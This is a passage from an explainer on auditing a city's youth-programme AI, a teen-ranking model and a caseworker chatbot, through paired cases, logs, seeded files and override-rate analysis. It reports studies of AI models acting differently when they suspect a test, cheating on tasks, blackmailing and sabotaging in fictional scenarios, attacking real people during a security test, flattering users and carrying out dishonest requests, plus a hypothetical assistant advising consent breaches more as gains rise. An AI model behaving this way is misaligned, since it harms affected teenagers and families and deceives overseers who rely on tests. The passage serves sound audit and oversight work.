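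*Ethics-based auditing* is a structured check of whether an organisation or system behaves consistently with moral principles. In *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Jakob Mökander and Luciano Floridi followed the drug company AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent such an audit. The main difficulties were familiar management problems: getting decentralised teams to apply the same standards, deciding what the audit should cover, explaining it to staff, and measuring whether it changed anything. Such an audit can show that a company has sensible procedures without showing what its systems recommend when a principle is inconvenient.

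The city's table gives a measure and a limit for each principle, so auditors can test the recommendations of two systems against them. The first system is the model that ranks teenagers. For the second, suppose the city has also given caseworkers a chatbot assistant, built on a commercial language model, that reads a teenager's file and advises on what to do next.

### What a principle costs the ranking model

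A ranking model can be run with and without a principle, and the difference is what the principle costs. Let B(L) be the number of exclusions that a list L should prevent, according to the city's own estimates. The cost of a principle is then

max B(L) over lists that meet all the *other* limits − max B(L) over lists that meet *all* the limits

A principle *binds* if removing it changes the best list. Suppose councillors adopted the reserve of 250 places for the highest-risk group, knowing that the list would then prevent ten fewer exclusions. Two years later the auditors repeat the calculation:

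| | At launch | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusions prevented without the reserve | 60 | 60 |
| Exclusions prevented with the reserve | 50 | 60 |
| Cost of the principle | 10 | 0 |
| Reserved places held by teenagers whom youth workers judge to be in serious difficulty | 220 of 250 | 90 of 250 |

If the reserve no longer reduces the number of exclusions prevented, mentors may have learned how to help the highest-risk group, in which case the city no longer has to choose. But the last row points to another explanation. The developers may have changed how the model measures risk in one of the yearly updates, so that the reserved places now go to teenagers with settled homes who respond well to mentoring. The reserve would still exist on paper, and the city could report ten more exclusions prevented. Only the youth workers' judgements provide evidence that the principle is no longer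 being followed.

Auditors can only roughly estimate how much benefit is lost by keeping a principle, because the underlying estimates of benefit are rough. They can be more confident about whether removing the principle changes the list, because that depends only on the model as the city runs it. They can test equal access in the same way. Consent and the right to reasons don't affect the ranking, but they take staff time and leave places unfilled.

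### Pairs of cases that differ in one fact

Auditors have to infer what a language model's advice depends on, because the model has no separate limit they can switch off. The simplest way is to compare its advice on two versions of a case that differ in one fact.

Auditors can test an assistant with pairs of cases that differ in one fact. In some pairs, that fact should change the advice. If a mentor asks to see a boy's file, for example, the answer should depend on whether the consent form is there. In other pairs, the advice should stay the same. If a head teacher asks whether to suspend a girl for swearing at a teacher, it should not matter whether her mother accepted or refused mentoring. Auditors need both kinds of pair because an assistant can fail either, and one that always advises caution would pass every test in which the right answer is "no".

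Clean pairs are hard to write. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) started with 200 everyday dilemmas and kept only the 18 that two language models labeled with the same conflicting values, rated as a strong fit for those values, and classified as open to reasonable disagreement. The city's auditors should at least ask a few caseworkers who don't know the purpose of a pair what they think differs between the two versions.

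Auditors also have to allow for chance, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. If an assistant gives its usual answer nine times out of ten, two runs of an identical case will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). So auditors should run each version about ten times. If the assistant recommends suspension in two of ten runs when the mother accepted mentoring and in seven of ten when she refused, her refusal is probably affecting the advice. A consistent gap over many such pairs would confirm that it is.

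In 2023, Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl reported that ChatGPT, asked repeatedly whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, sometimes argued for it and sometimes against. Later models are more consistent, but the problem remains. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) gave several leading models an ethical stance to follow, made minimal changes to the scenarios, and still found significant inconsistency. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) presented dilemmas with and without a text describing the consequences. Between 73% and 97% of decisions stayed the same when the text was added, depending on the model, with 84% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 16% of Claude's decisions that changed are not necessarily faults, since consequences are often a good reason to change a decision. A city that uses such figures has to decide beforehand which changes would be justified.

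### Rewording the request

Caseworkers will describe the same case in different ways, so auditors should also change the wording while keeping the facts the same. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen, 2026) reports the largest test of this kind, with 129,156 judgements on personal dilemmas from four models that are now old. Superficial edits reversed 7.5% of the judgements, which is hardly more than chance, because judgements also changed in 4–13% of cases when the text stayed the same. Telling the same story from a different person's point of view reversed 24.3%. In more than a third of the dilemmas, the judgement was stable under superficial edits but changed with the point of view, so a test that only swaps synonyms would have missed most of the instability.

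Some of these reversals may be reasonable. A sensible adviser who hears only one side of a quarrel, whether the boy's or the teacher's, will wonder what the other would say. The instability was also concentrated in morally ambiguous cases. The auditors should therefore count a reversal as a breach only where the city's principles and the facts in the file settle the answer regardless of who tells the story, as they do when the question is whether a form is missing.

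### Raising the gain from a breach

An assistant that respects consent when nothing is at stake may stop doing so when a breach would help the city's figures. To find out, the auditors write 50 cases in which the target and a principle conflict. In one, a group of families has not yet replied, and a caseworker asks whether mentors can start reading the files anyway. Each case has four versions, which differ only in how many exclusions the early start would prevent:

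| Exclusions that the breach would prevent | Cases | Breaches advised | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| 5 | 50 | 6 | 12% |
| 10 | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| All levels | 200 | 24 | 12% |

The most important result, which the 12% average doesn't show, is that the assistant breaks the principle more often when there is more to gain from breaking it. With 50 cases per level, the true rate could be between about 19% and 44% at the top level and up to about 11% at the bottom, so chance is unlikely to explain the rise.

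The average also depends on the auditors' mix of cases. If they had written 170 cases at the lowest level and ten at each of the others, the same assistant would be expected to advise eight breaches in 200, or 4%. A supplier could get a reassuring figure by changing the mix, without changing the assistant, so the city should set a separate limit for each level, for example 5%. Fifty cases are too few to show that an assistant meets that limit, because even if the assistant advised no breaches in them, its true rate could be as high as about 6%.

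A principle should give way if enough is at stake, so the city has to write down its exceptions before the test. Most people accept danger to a child as an exception to confidentiality. A mentor who learns that a boy's stepfather is beating him, for example, should call child protection without waiting for a signature. A better exclusion figure is the kind of gain that should not override consent, so the four levels should use gains of that kind. The auditors can test the real exceptions with separate pairs, because an assistant that refuses to share anything even when a child is in danger has also failed.

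### Checking the reasons it gives

Suppose the assistant advises against opening a file in 40 cases and each time gives the missing consent form as its reason. The auditors add a signed form to each file and ask again. If the advice changes in 36 of the 40 cases, the stated reason is mostly accurate. If it changes in only 10, something else influenced the advice. The auditors can then change facts the assistant never mentioned, such as the name of the school, to look for the other cause.

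Another check tests whether the assistant's stated reasons help people predict its advice. One group of caseworkers reads the assistant's advice and reasons in ten cases, while a second group reads only the advice. Both groups then predict its advice in ten new cases. If the first group predicts no better than the second, the reasons add nothing to what the advice already shows about how the assistant decides.

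The principles a model states may not be what produced its recommendation. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) scored models' moral explanations on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's scale, which runs from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. Each model's explanations scored almost the same across six dilemmas, with an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect) above 0.90, while the paper puts the human figure well below 0.60. This uniformity doesn't prove that the explanations are empty rhetoric, since a person with firm convictions might also argue at the same level throughout. But if a model's explanations sound equally high-minded whatever the question, their tone doesn't show what produced the answers.

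An audit needs to examine what an assistant recommends, as well as what it says a principle requires. In July 2026, while taking a computer security test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They found that the model frequently attacked even in versions where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models produced similar results. An assistant could likewise explain the city's consent rule correctly and then advise a caseworker to ignore it.

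Staff are unlikely to notice on their own when a recommendation contradicts its stated principles, because people are drawn to reasons they agree with. Park and colleagues gave 121 people a choice of three AI advisers for everyday dilemmas. The most popular, with 40% of choices, was designed to appeal to the person's own values while recommending the *opposite* of what those values favoured. Some participants may have wanted to hear the other side, but a caseworker's approval of an explanation is still weak evidence that the advice follows from it.

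### How far a fix carries over

When an assistant fails, its supplier will probably train it on similar cases until it passes. How much that improves its behaviour elsewhere depends on what the training contains, as Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found at Anthropic. They used fictional situations in which a model with a strong goal could reach it by blackmail, sabotage or framing somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of runs. They then trained it in several ways:

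- About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%.
- Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%.
- Conversations in which a *user* faced a dilemma and the AI gave careful advice did as well as the best test-like examples, with about a twenty-eighth as much training text.

The last result is the most useful, because these conversations barely resembled the test. Training on them also improved the model's results in a broader audit, whereas training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour there. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like cases, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Such training can therefore leave auditors worse off, because the test no longer detects the problem even though most of it remains.

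Other evidence from Anthropic is mixed. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives more reason for hope. AI agents invented training methods against ten known failures, including deception and flattery, and the best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained for, in longer conversations, and on larger models. Those failures already had good public tests, though, whereas no public test exists for whether an assistant respects a family's refusal in one city's youth programme.

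The city can't tell in advance which kind of fix it has bought, so the auditors should keep some cases secret from the supplier and make them differ from the known cases in form as well as in detail. For example, if the supplier has corrected the advice on missing consent forms, the auditors can ask the assistant to draft a letter to a family that refused consent, or to summarise a file for a mentor who has no right to see all of it.

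### When the model suspects a test

If the auditors have the right version, the ranking model produces the same list in a test as in ordinary use, but a language model may respond differently. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* uses that term for a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, and warns that some models then appear safer and more cooperative than they are.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation 96% of the time. Considering this possibility need not change the model's behavior. Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, asks the model to act consistently "whether or not you think you're being tested or observed". But cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) reports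 that in 43% of Anthropic's own audit transcripts for the released model, a judge connected internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice. The post complains that Anthropic published little about the effect's size or direction.

A model may behave better or worse in a test than in real use. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a sentence to a task saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it, while the previous version's rate barely changed (57% and 53%). This was a quick experiment on a single task. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite pattern at OpenAI, where all six models they studied behaved less safely in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model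 that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for did, and a correct description and a false one moved the results in opposite directions. A model that mistakes a consent test for a test of helpfulness might therefore fail it.

Auditors cannot correct a test result by adding a safety margin, because they don't know in which direction the result is wrong. They also shouldn't excuse a breach just because the model thought the case was fictional. In the replications of the July incident, Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were simulated, and Järviniemi and colleagues judged its justifications invalid. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

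Auditors can avoid much of this by using logged requests. The city records what caseworkers ask and what the assistant advises when nobody is testing it. Suppose the auditors find 120 requests from last month in which a consent form was missing or a family had refused, and the assistant advised a breach in nine of them, or 7.5%, compared with 2% to 4% in the test cases with small gains. The gap might mean that the assistant behaves better when it recognises a test, or that real cases are messier than invented ones. To separate the two explanations, the auditors can copy real requests, replace the names, change one fact and submit them through the caseworkers' ordinary system, so that the tests look almost the same as normal requests.

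A month of logs may contain only two or three cases in which breaking a principle would have brought a large gain, so logs can't replace invented cases. Logs also hold private details about teenagers, so auditors need the same safeguards for them as for any other file. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) likewise combines fixed tests with monitoring of real use and deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave.

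### Whose principles count

Whether advice counts as a breach depends on whose rules the auditors apply. Suppose a 14-year-old tells his mentor in confidence that he smokes cannabis, and the mentor asks the assistant whether to tell the boy's mother.

The auditors could start with the supplier's published rules, such as Anthropic's constitution. These are the same for every customer and cover situations that nobody in the city has imagined. The company chose them and trained its model on them, so it would have little reason to call them an unfair standard. But it wrote them for users all over the world, and they are unlikely to settle what a mentor in this city owes a mother. The company can also rewrite them next year.

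A professional code comes closer. Social workers have dealt with confidences like this one for generations, and their codes reflect what went wrong. A regulator can also bar a social worker from practising for a serious breach, a sanction that doesn't apply to chatbots. But these codes are written for practitioners who know their clients, so they offer little help with ranking 20,000 teenagers, most of whom no caseworker has met.

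The people who have to live with the answer can recognise a harm that no expert would have listed, as the Hawaiian teachers did with the pineapple puzzle. Helping to write a rule also gives them a reason to accept it that they wouldn't have with a company's document. But they disagree with one another. Most parents on a panel might want to know about the cannabis, while the teenagers explain that nobody would tell a mentor anything again if parents were told. If the parents outnumber the teenagers, a vote would expose the people the rule should protect. A panel's involvement can also make a decision it opposed look legitimate, as could have happened in Amsterdam if the Participation Council had kept quiet about its objections to Smart Check.

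A youth programme should not avoid the argument about values by letting the assistant follow those of whoever is asking, because the teenager bears the consequences of the advice the caseworker asks for.

The city would do better to treat the professional code as a minimum that no vote can lower, and to let a panel with separate seats for teenagers and parents decide what the code leaves open. Elected councillors should then approve the result, since voters can remove them. The supplier's rules remain useful for checking whether the supplier follows them. Research on public attitudes gives some support to having people set the rules and software apply them. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) found in five studies that people rated AI above humans in the role of upholding rules made by others, because they thought it had no ulterior motives.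 These studies measured people's trust in AI, which an assistant would not deserve if it respected consent less as the gain rose.

Auditors can show councillors how much the choice matters by scoring the same 200 answers twice, once against the professional code alone and once with the panel's additions. Suppose 24 answers breach the code alone and 60 breach the expanded version. Councillors should then read for themselves the 36 answers that breach only the panel's additions.

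## Testing whether people stop using their own moral judgement

An assistant could pass every test of its advice and still do harm if caseworkers got so used to following it that they stopped asking what was right. Auditors therefore have to test the caseworkers too. Most of the evidence comes from short experiments, which show how AI can influence a single decision but provide little information about how a year of daily use affects someone's judgement.

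### Setting a goal for a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied people who give instructions to machines. In their main task, a participant observes ten die rolls in private and reports each result. A reported 1 earns one US cent, a reported 2 earns two cents, and so on up to six. An honest person earns about 35 cents on average, while someone who reports a six every time earns 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine do it:

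| Who reports | What the participant does | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reports each roll | 95% |
| A machine that follows rules | States which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine that learns from examples | Picks one of three sets of past reports, from honest to fully dishonest | About 50% |
| A machine that pursues a goal | Sets a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

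Köbis and colleagues think people avoid lying partly because they don't want to see themselves as liars. Someone who writes the rule "if the die shows 2, report 6" has to spell out the lie, but turning a dial towards profit can get the machine to misreport without spelling it out. A dial setting is vaguer than a false report, so the percentages aren't perfectly comparable, but the pattern held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead. It also held in a second experiment, where participants could choose whether to delegate and about half did.

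A programme director who would never write "leave out teenagers in foster care" might tell the developers to "maximise completion" and get a list that leaves them out. Auditors should ask who set each goal and have the developers write out whom it favours, so that the director has to approve an explicit rule.

In later experiments, participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language. About a quarter of the instructions for the die-roll task asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those meant for a person and those meant for a machine. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the project's 13 studies and more than 8,000 participants, reports that people carried out 42% of the fully dishonest requests, even though they could earn a bonus for complying, while the language model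 GPT-4 carried out 93%. In a second task, where participants could hide income from a tax that went to the Red Cross, people complied with 26% of fully dishonest requests and GPT-4 with 61%. An organisation that replaces staff with software may therefore lose people who would have refused a bad order.

The researchers also tested three warnings: a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting. The ban worked best, especially when it came at the end of the user's instructions, but warnings usually reduced cheating without eliminating it. A ban this specific also has to be written separately for each task. For example, the city could tell the assistant, in each request about a teenager's file, never to advise opening the file without a consent form.

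The four models in these tests (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) are now old, so the compliance rates may not apply to current models. The results in the table measure what people asked for, so they don't depend on how any language model behaved.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Advice can also weaken people's principles by assuring them that they have done nothing wrong. *Sycophancy* is a language model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them excessively. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on requests for advice, statements about harmful or dishonest acts, and Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This figure is probably a difference in percentage points, because the models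 affirmed 51% of the Reddit posters while the human verdicts affirmed none, and a percentage increase from zero can't be calculated.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those whose chatbot endorsed their actions rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. A less friendly tone did not reduce them, and neither did telling participants that the reply came from an AI.

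Participants rated the endorsing replies as better and said they were more likely to come back for similar advice. A city that used a satisfaction survey to compare versions of its assistant would therefore tend to choose the one that makes people less willing to apologise.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because participants often read neutral replies as approval. The difference in willingness to apologise between people who used the approving chatbot and those who used the disapproving one could therefore come partly from the disapproving chatbot making people more willing. The researchers measured what people intended to do after one conversation, not whether they later apologised.

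One possible cause is that the endorsing replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often. Auditors can look for this in the assistant's logs. For example, when a caseworker asks whether she was right to remove a boy from his group, they can check whether the answer considers how the boy might see it.

### Reasons, conformity and blame

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 18 moral dilemmas to 165 people in Russia. One group answered on its own. The others first heard answers that mostly went against common moral views, either from six actors posing as participants on a video call, from a supposed AI (actually recordings in a robotic voice) that gave only its answers, or from the same AI with a sentence or two of reasons. The AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the actors did, and the AI that gave only answers influenced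 them less.

Participants said their answers aloud and also wrote them on a private form. In the group with the actors, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% for the AI that gave reasons and 0.8% for the AI that did not. Many people had apparently agreed with the actors in public but kept their own opinion. Those who went along with the AI's reasons seem to have accepted them. If so, advice with reasons may be more dangerous in an office than social pressure, because a caseworker who has only pretended to agree can still object later.

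This is weak evidence. With about 41 people in each group, the experiment could not show that the AI and the actors had equal influence. Nobody recorded what participants thought before they heard the advice. The description of the conformity score is also confusing, because a closer match to the baseline counts as more conformity, even though the baseline comes from people who heard no advice. The city should still check for the effect, because it has promised families specific reasons, and those reasons could also lead staff to accept bad recommendations. Auditors can show some caseworkers a faulty recommendation with reasons and others the same recommendation without them.

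People may also follow advice because they expect less blame if it turns out to be wrong. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), 633 people judged others who had kept 100 points for themselves instead of keeping 60 and giving 40 to a charity. Each judge could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point spent took three from the selfish person. On average, judges spent 5.41 points when that person had received no advice, 4.34 when the advice was to act selfishly, and 6.12 when it was to share.

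The judges punished people just as much whether the advice came from an AI or a human, although they held people who followed selfish advice more responsible when it came from an AI. The experiment involved small sums and no professional duties, but a caseworker may face similar incentives. If she approves a bad recommendation, her manager may partly excuse her, and if she rejects a good one, he may blame her more than if she had never seen it. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that staff may not dare to override a system in case it later proves right. The city should promise not to penalise anyone for a well-reasoned override, even if it was a mistake.

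### Moral deskilling

The philosopher Shannon Vallor uses the term *moral deskilling* for the loss of moral abilities through lack of practice. A caseworker learns through practice to notice that a girl has gone quiet, or to weigh a mother's fear of social workers against her son's need for help. If software makes these judgements for her, she gets less practice, and a new colleague may never learn to make them.

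AI recommendations could plausibly lead people to stop using their own moral judgement, but few researchers have tested this. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) examined 937 papers and found that most of the literature on moral deskilling consists of conceptual arguments and narrative reviews. The 584 empirical papers covered all kinds of mental harm, and only 21 of them concerned recent AI. The reviewers searched only for negative effects, so their collection cannot show how often technology improves people's judgement.

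The closest field evidence concerns a medical skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study of experienced doctors who examined patients' bowels for growths that can become cancerous. After their hospitals introduced AI assistance, the doctors found such a growth in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI, down from 28.4%. The study was not randomised, so other changes could explain the fall, and an earlier randomised trial of the same kind of AI had found that it did not improve detection. Research on pilots suggests that the abilities most at risk are keeping track of a situation, diagnosing a failure and deciding what to do next. Automation weakened these abilities but left the pilots' manual skills largely intact.

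*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) suggests that a focus on virtue and self-reflection could help people replace lost technical skills with better judgement. For example, a caseworker who no longer has to search through attendance records might spend that time talking to families, and the city can check whether she does.

### Could enforced cooperation reduce the number of cooperative people?

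A community could also become less moral without anybody's character changing. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) shows how, using a mathematical model in which strangers meet in pairs. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

Selfish people care only about points, so they always defect if they can. *Conditional cooperators* value mutual cooperation at an extra 3 points. With these numbers, they cooperate if they think the other person is at least 50% likely to do the same. Nobody can see who is which type. If fewer than half the population are conditional cooperators, everybody defects and gets 1 point.

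Now suppose people can let a "moral AI" that always cooperates act for them, and others can see that they are using it. A conditional cooperator who meets a user of the moral AI knows that cooperation is safe, so she cooperates. But a selfish person can exploit that user. If a third of the population are conditional cooperators, the model predicts that 60% of them will use the moral AI. Conditional cooperators then earn 1.16 points on average, and selfish people earn 1.80.

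Selfish people and conditional cooperators both do better on average than before, but selfish people gain more. Ao and Wu assume that the more successful type becomes more common over time, so the share of conditional cooperators falls from a third towards a sixth. At that point nobody wants the moral AI any more, and everybody defects again.

The result depends on the assumptions that people meet at random, cannot avoid each other, and tend to become like those who earn more. Ao and Wu also vary two others:

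- If people notice the other person's AI only 80% of the time, fewer people find the moral AI worth using, and the decline stops earlier, at about 21%.
- If the AI fails to enforce cooperation 10% of the time, it stays attractive for longer, and the decline continues to about 15.5%.

If people in the model can refuse to deal with anyone who does not use the moral AI, selfish people may adopt it as well. Everybody then earns 3 points, and neither type gains on the other. The model also allows outcomes in which selfish people keep their advantage.

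No data yet show this happening, but the city could create a similar problem. Suppose one office's software blocks every placement without a consent form, while other offices can skip the form and fill places faster. If the city promotes people for filling places, it will end up with managers who skip consent. The city could avoid this by using the same block in every office. Auditors can also check whether staff who insist on consent are promoted less often.

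### When AI supports moral conduct

Some of the same research suggests that AI can help people behave better. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments discussed or read about a conflict, then wrote to the other person involved. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of those who had received disapproving AI replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsing ones. Köbis and colleagues also cite a 2022 experiment by Fernández Domingos and colleagues, in which delegating decisions to artificial agents made people more prosocial in a game about avoiding a shared loss.

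Software can also apply an agreed rule more consistently than a busy person. Nyilasy and colleagues describe this advantage as procedural, since the software can check every supplier against a rule that forbids forced labour but does not decide whether forced labour is wrong. Similarly, a system can block every placement that lacks a consent form, but it won't detect that a mother signed the form because she was afraid to refuse.

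Social workers in the Colorado child-protection trial also seem to have done better with a risk score, without simply following it. Since AI can improve or weaken people's judgement, the city has to measure how its own system affects its staff.

### What an override rate leaves out

The easiest measure is the *override rate*, the share of recommendations that staff reject. A low rate doesn't show on its own whether staff are using their own judgement. Suppose two offices each reject 30 of 1,000 recommendations, an override rate of 3%. In the first, 30 recommendations were wrong and staff caught all of them. In the second, 150 were wrong and staff caught 30, so 120 bad recommendations got through. A third office might have the same rate because a caseworker who dislikes one of the schools rejected 30 good recommendations.

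A higher rate isn't necessarily better. The French data protection authority, CNIL (2024), warns that human intervention can make results worse when people accept a system's suggestions blindly or reject them on principle. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) says that a system probably should not be in use if staff have to correct it constantly.

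Auditors learn more from the reasons staff give for their decisions. The ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, tells organisations to log each override with the reason for it. The city should also ask staff for a sentence explaining each approval in a random sample, because they may be approving recommendations without thought. A reason such as "The boy who bullied her is in that group" shows that someone considered the girl's situation, while "Not suitable" does not. Auditors can measure what share of the reasons mention something specific to the teenager that the model couldn't have known, and check whether that share falls over time.

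They also need to find out whether the decisions were right. Reviewers can judge a mix of cases in which the caseworker approved or overrode the recommendation, without seeing the recommendation or the caseworker's decision. The EDPS checklist recommends sampling logged decisions with different types of outcome, and gives 10% as an example sample size.

### Decisions made without the advice

To see how a recommendation changes a caseworker's judgement, auditors need to know what the caseworker thought before seeing it. The city's caseworkers normally see only teenagers whom the model has picked, so receiving a file already tells them what the model recommends. For this test, auditors mix old files from above and below the model's cut-off and remove the names and scores. Each caseworker decides who should get a place and writes down a reason, then sees the model's recommendation and decides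 again.

Suppose staff judge 200 such files and disagree with the model on 50. Independent reviewers have already concluded that the model judged 25 of these teenagers correctly and the other 25 incorrectly.

| | At launch | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Staff switch to the model's view when it is right | 15 of 25 | 22 of 25 |
| Staff switch to the model's view when it is wrong | 5 of 25 | 20 of 25 |

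At launch, the model's advice corrected more mistakes than it caused. Six months later, staff deferred to the model almost as often when it was wrong as when it was right. From the override rate alone, an auditor could tell only that staff agreed with the model more often.

Asking caseworkers to decide before they see the AI's advice takes extra time, so the city could require it for a random tenth of ordinary cases. It may also protect their judgement, because they have to form their own opinion first. But they might then defend their first answer out of pride, so auditors should check that they still accept good corrections.

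The EDPS checklist also recommends testing staff periodically without the system, which gives them practice too. If the city hides some pupils' scores to keep a comparison group, teachers' nominations of those pupils will provide real cases without a recommendation. Caseworkers should take turns handling these cases, because if one experienced colleague handles them all, everyone else will get out of practice.

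### Seeded cases

A *seeded case* is an invented file with a known fault, which auditors place among ordinary work to see whether staff notice the fault. The EDPS's report on oversight describes a 2023 experiment that used the same idea. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI, some of which were wrong. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, regardless of experience.

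*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a procedure for science that the city could also use. Auditors first determine the correct answer independently and keep a verified copy of a sound file. They then change one thing, so they know exactly what a reviewer should notice. Finally, they compare people given ordinary instructions with people told to look for errors.

In at least some of the files, finding the fault must take moral judgement. Noticing a missing form only shows that someone follows a checklist. To test whether she thinks about the teenager, the auditors need a file in which every form is in order but the placement would still be wrong.

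A seeded case must never affect a real family. The EDPS checklist allows planted anomalies only where they don't harm anyone or impair the work of the staff. For the city, that means several precautions:

- The auditors invent the teenager, the family and the history, and do not adapt a recognisable case.
- A hidden marker stops the software from sending a letter, reserving a place or using the file to train the model.
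- The file gives a telephone number that an auditor answers. A careful caseworker will ring the school, and she would otherwise discover that the pupil doesn't exist.
- No file contains anything that would oblige her to call the police or child protection at once.
- The city tells staff that it runs such tests, but not when. It reports results for the whole office and doesn't use them to discipline anyone.

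Seeded files take time away from real ones. At ten minutes each, 120 files take 20 hours, so the city should reduce the ordinary caseload during a test.

### Reading the results

Suppose the auditors write 240 faulty files, shuffle them, and use 120 at launch and 120 six months later. Twelve caseworkers each get ten per round. Every file comes with a recommendation to offer a place, and every fault is a good reason not to approve it yet:

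| Fault | Accepted at launch | Accepted six months later |
|---|---|---|
| No consent form | 4 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| A wrong fact, such as a hospital stay recorded as truancy | 6 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| A placement that would harm the teenager, such as a group that includes someone who bullied her | 8 of 40 | 26 of 40 |
| Total | 18 of 120 (15%) | 42 of 120 (35%) |

The share of faulty files that staff accept has risen by 20 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is

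0.20 ± 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 120 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 120)

or about 9 to 31 points. This treats the files as independent, but some caseworkers are more careful than others. With an intra-cluster correlation of 0.1, the interval widens to about 5 to 35 points, which still rules out no change.

Most of the increase comes from the placements that would harm the teenager. Caseworkers still notice missing forms, and the increase for wrong facts could be chance. Auditors who seeded only missing forms would have found almost no change and might have concluded that caseworkers were as careful as before.

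Someone who rejected every file would accept no faulty ones, so the auditors also need to measure how often staff accept good recommendations. Suppose that in each round they sample 120 real recommendations that independent reviewers consider sound, and staff accepted 108 (90%) at launch and 114 (95%) six months later. The gap between the acceptance rates for sound and faulty files has shrunk from 75 percentage points to 60. Staff are accepting more recommendations of both kinds and have become worse at telling good ones from bad.

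The true decline may be larger, because people can get better at these tests with practice. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people checked an AI agent's work that contained hidden defects, such as a billing program that ignored refunds, and their checking improved in the second round. The results also show why auditors should look at how people check as well as whether they catch the fault. Of 71 attempts at tasks with a hidden defect, 35 produced evidence that could have revealed it, but people did not always recognise what they had found. Similarly, a caseworker who rings the school, hears about the bullying and approves the place anyway needs different help from one who never rings.

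The caseload may have grown, or experienced staff may have left, so the result does not prove that six months with the list damaged anyone's moral judgement. To narrow down the cause, the auditors can give caseworkers more files with the same kinds of fault but no recommendation. If the caseworkers accept only about 15% of these, they can still judge for themselves but defer to the list when they have it. If they still accept about 35%, the list's presence is not the immediate cause. The auditors can then tell some of them to look for reasons a place might harm the teenager. If those caseworkers find the faults, they still have the skill but are too rushed to use it or have got out of the habit. If they don't, they may have lost the skill, or the office may have hired people who never learned it.

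## Who must audit, and what should follow from a finding

Suppose the auditors tell the programme director that her caseworkers now approve most of the placements that would harm a teenager. She could take no action and hire a less critical firm next year. To prevent that, the city has to decide before the audit who chooses and pays the auditors, who reads their report, and what must happen after a bad result.

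### Who chooses and pays the auditors

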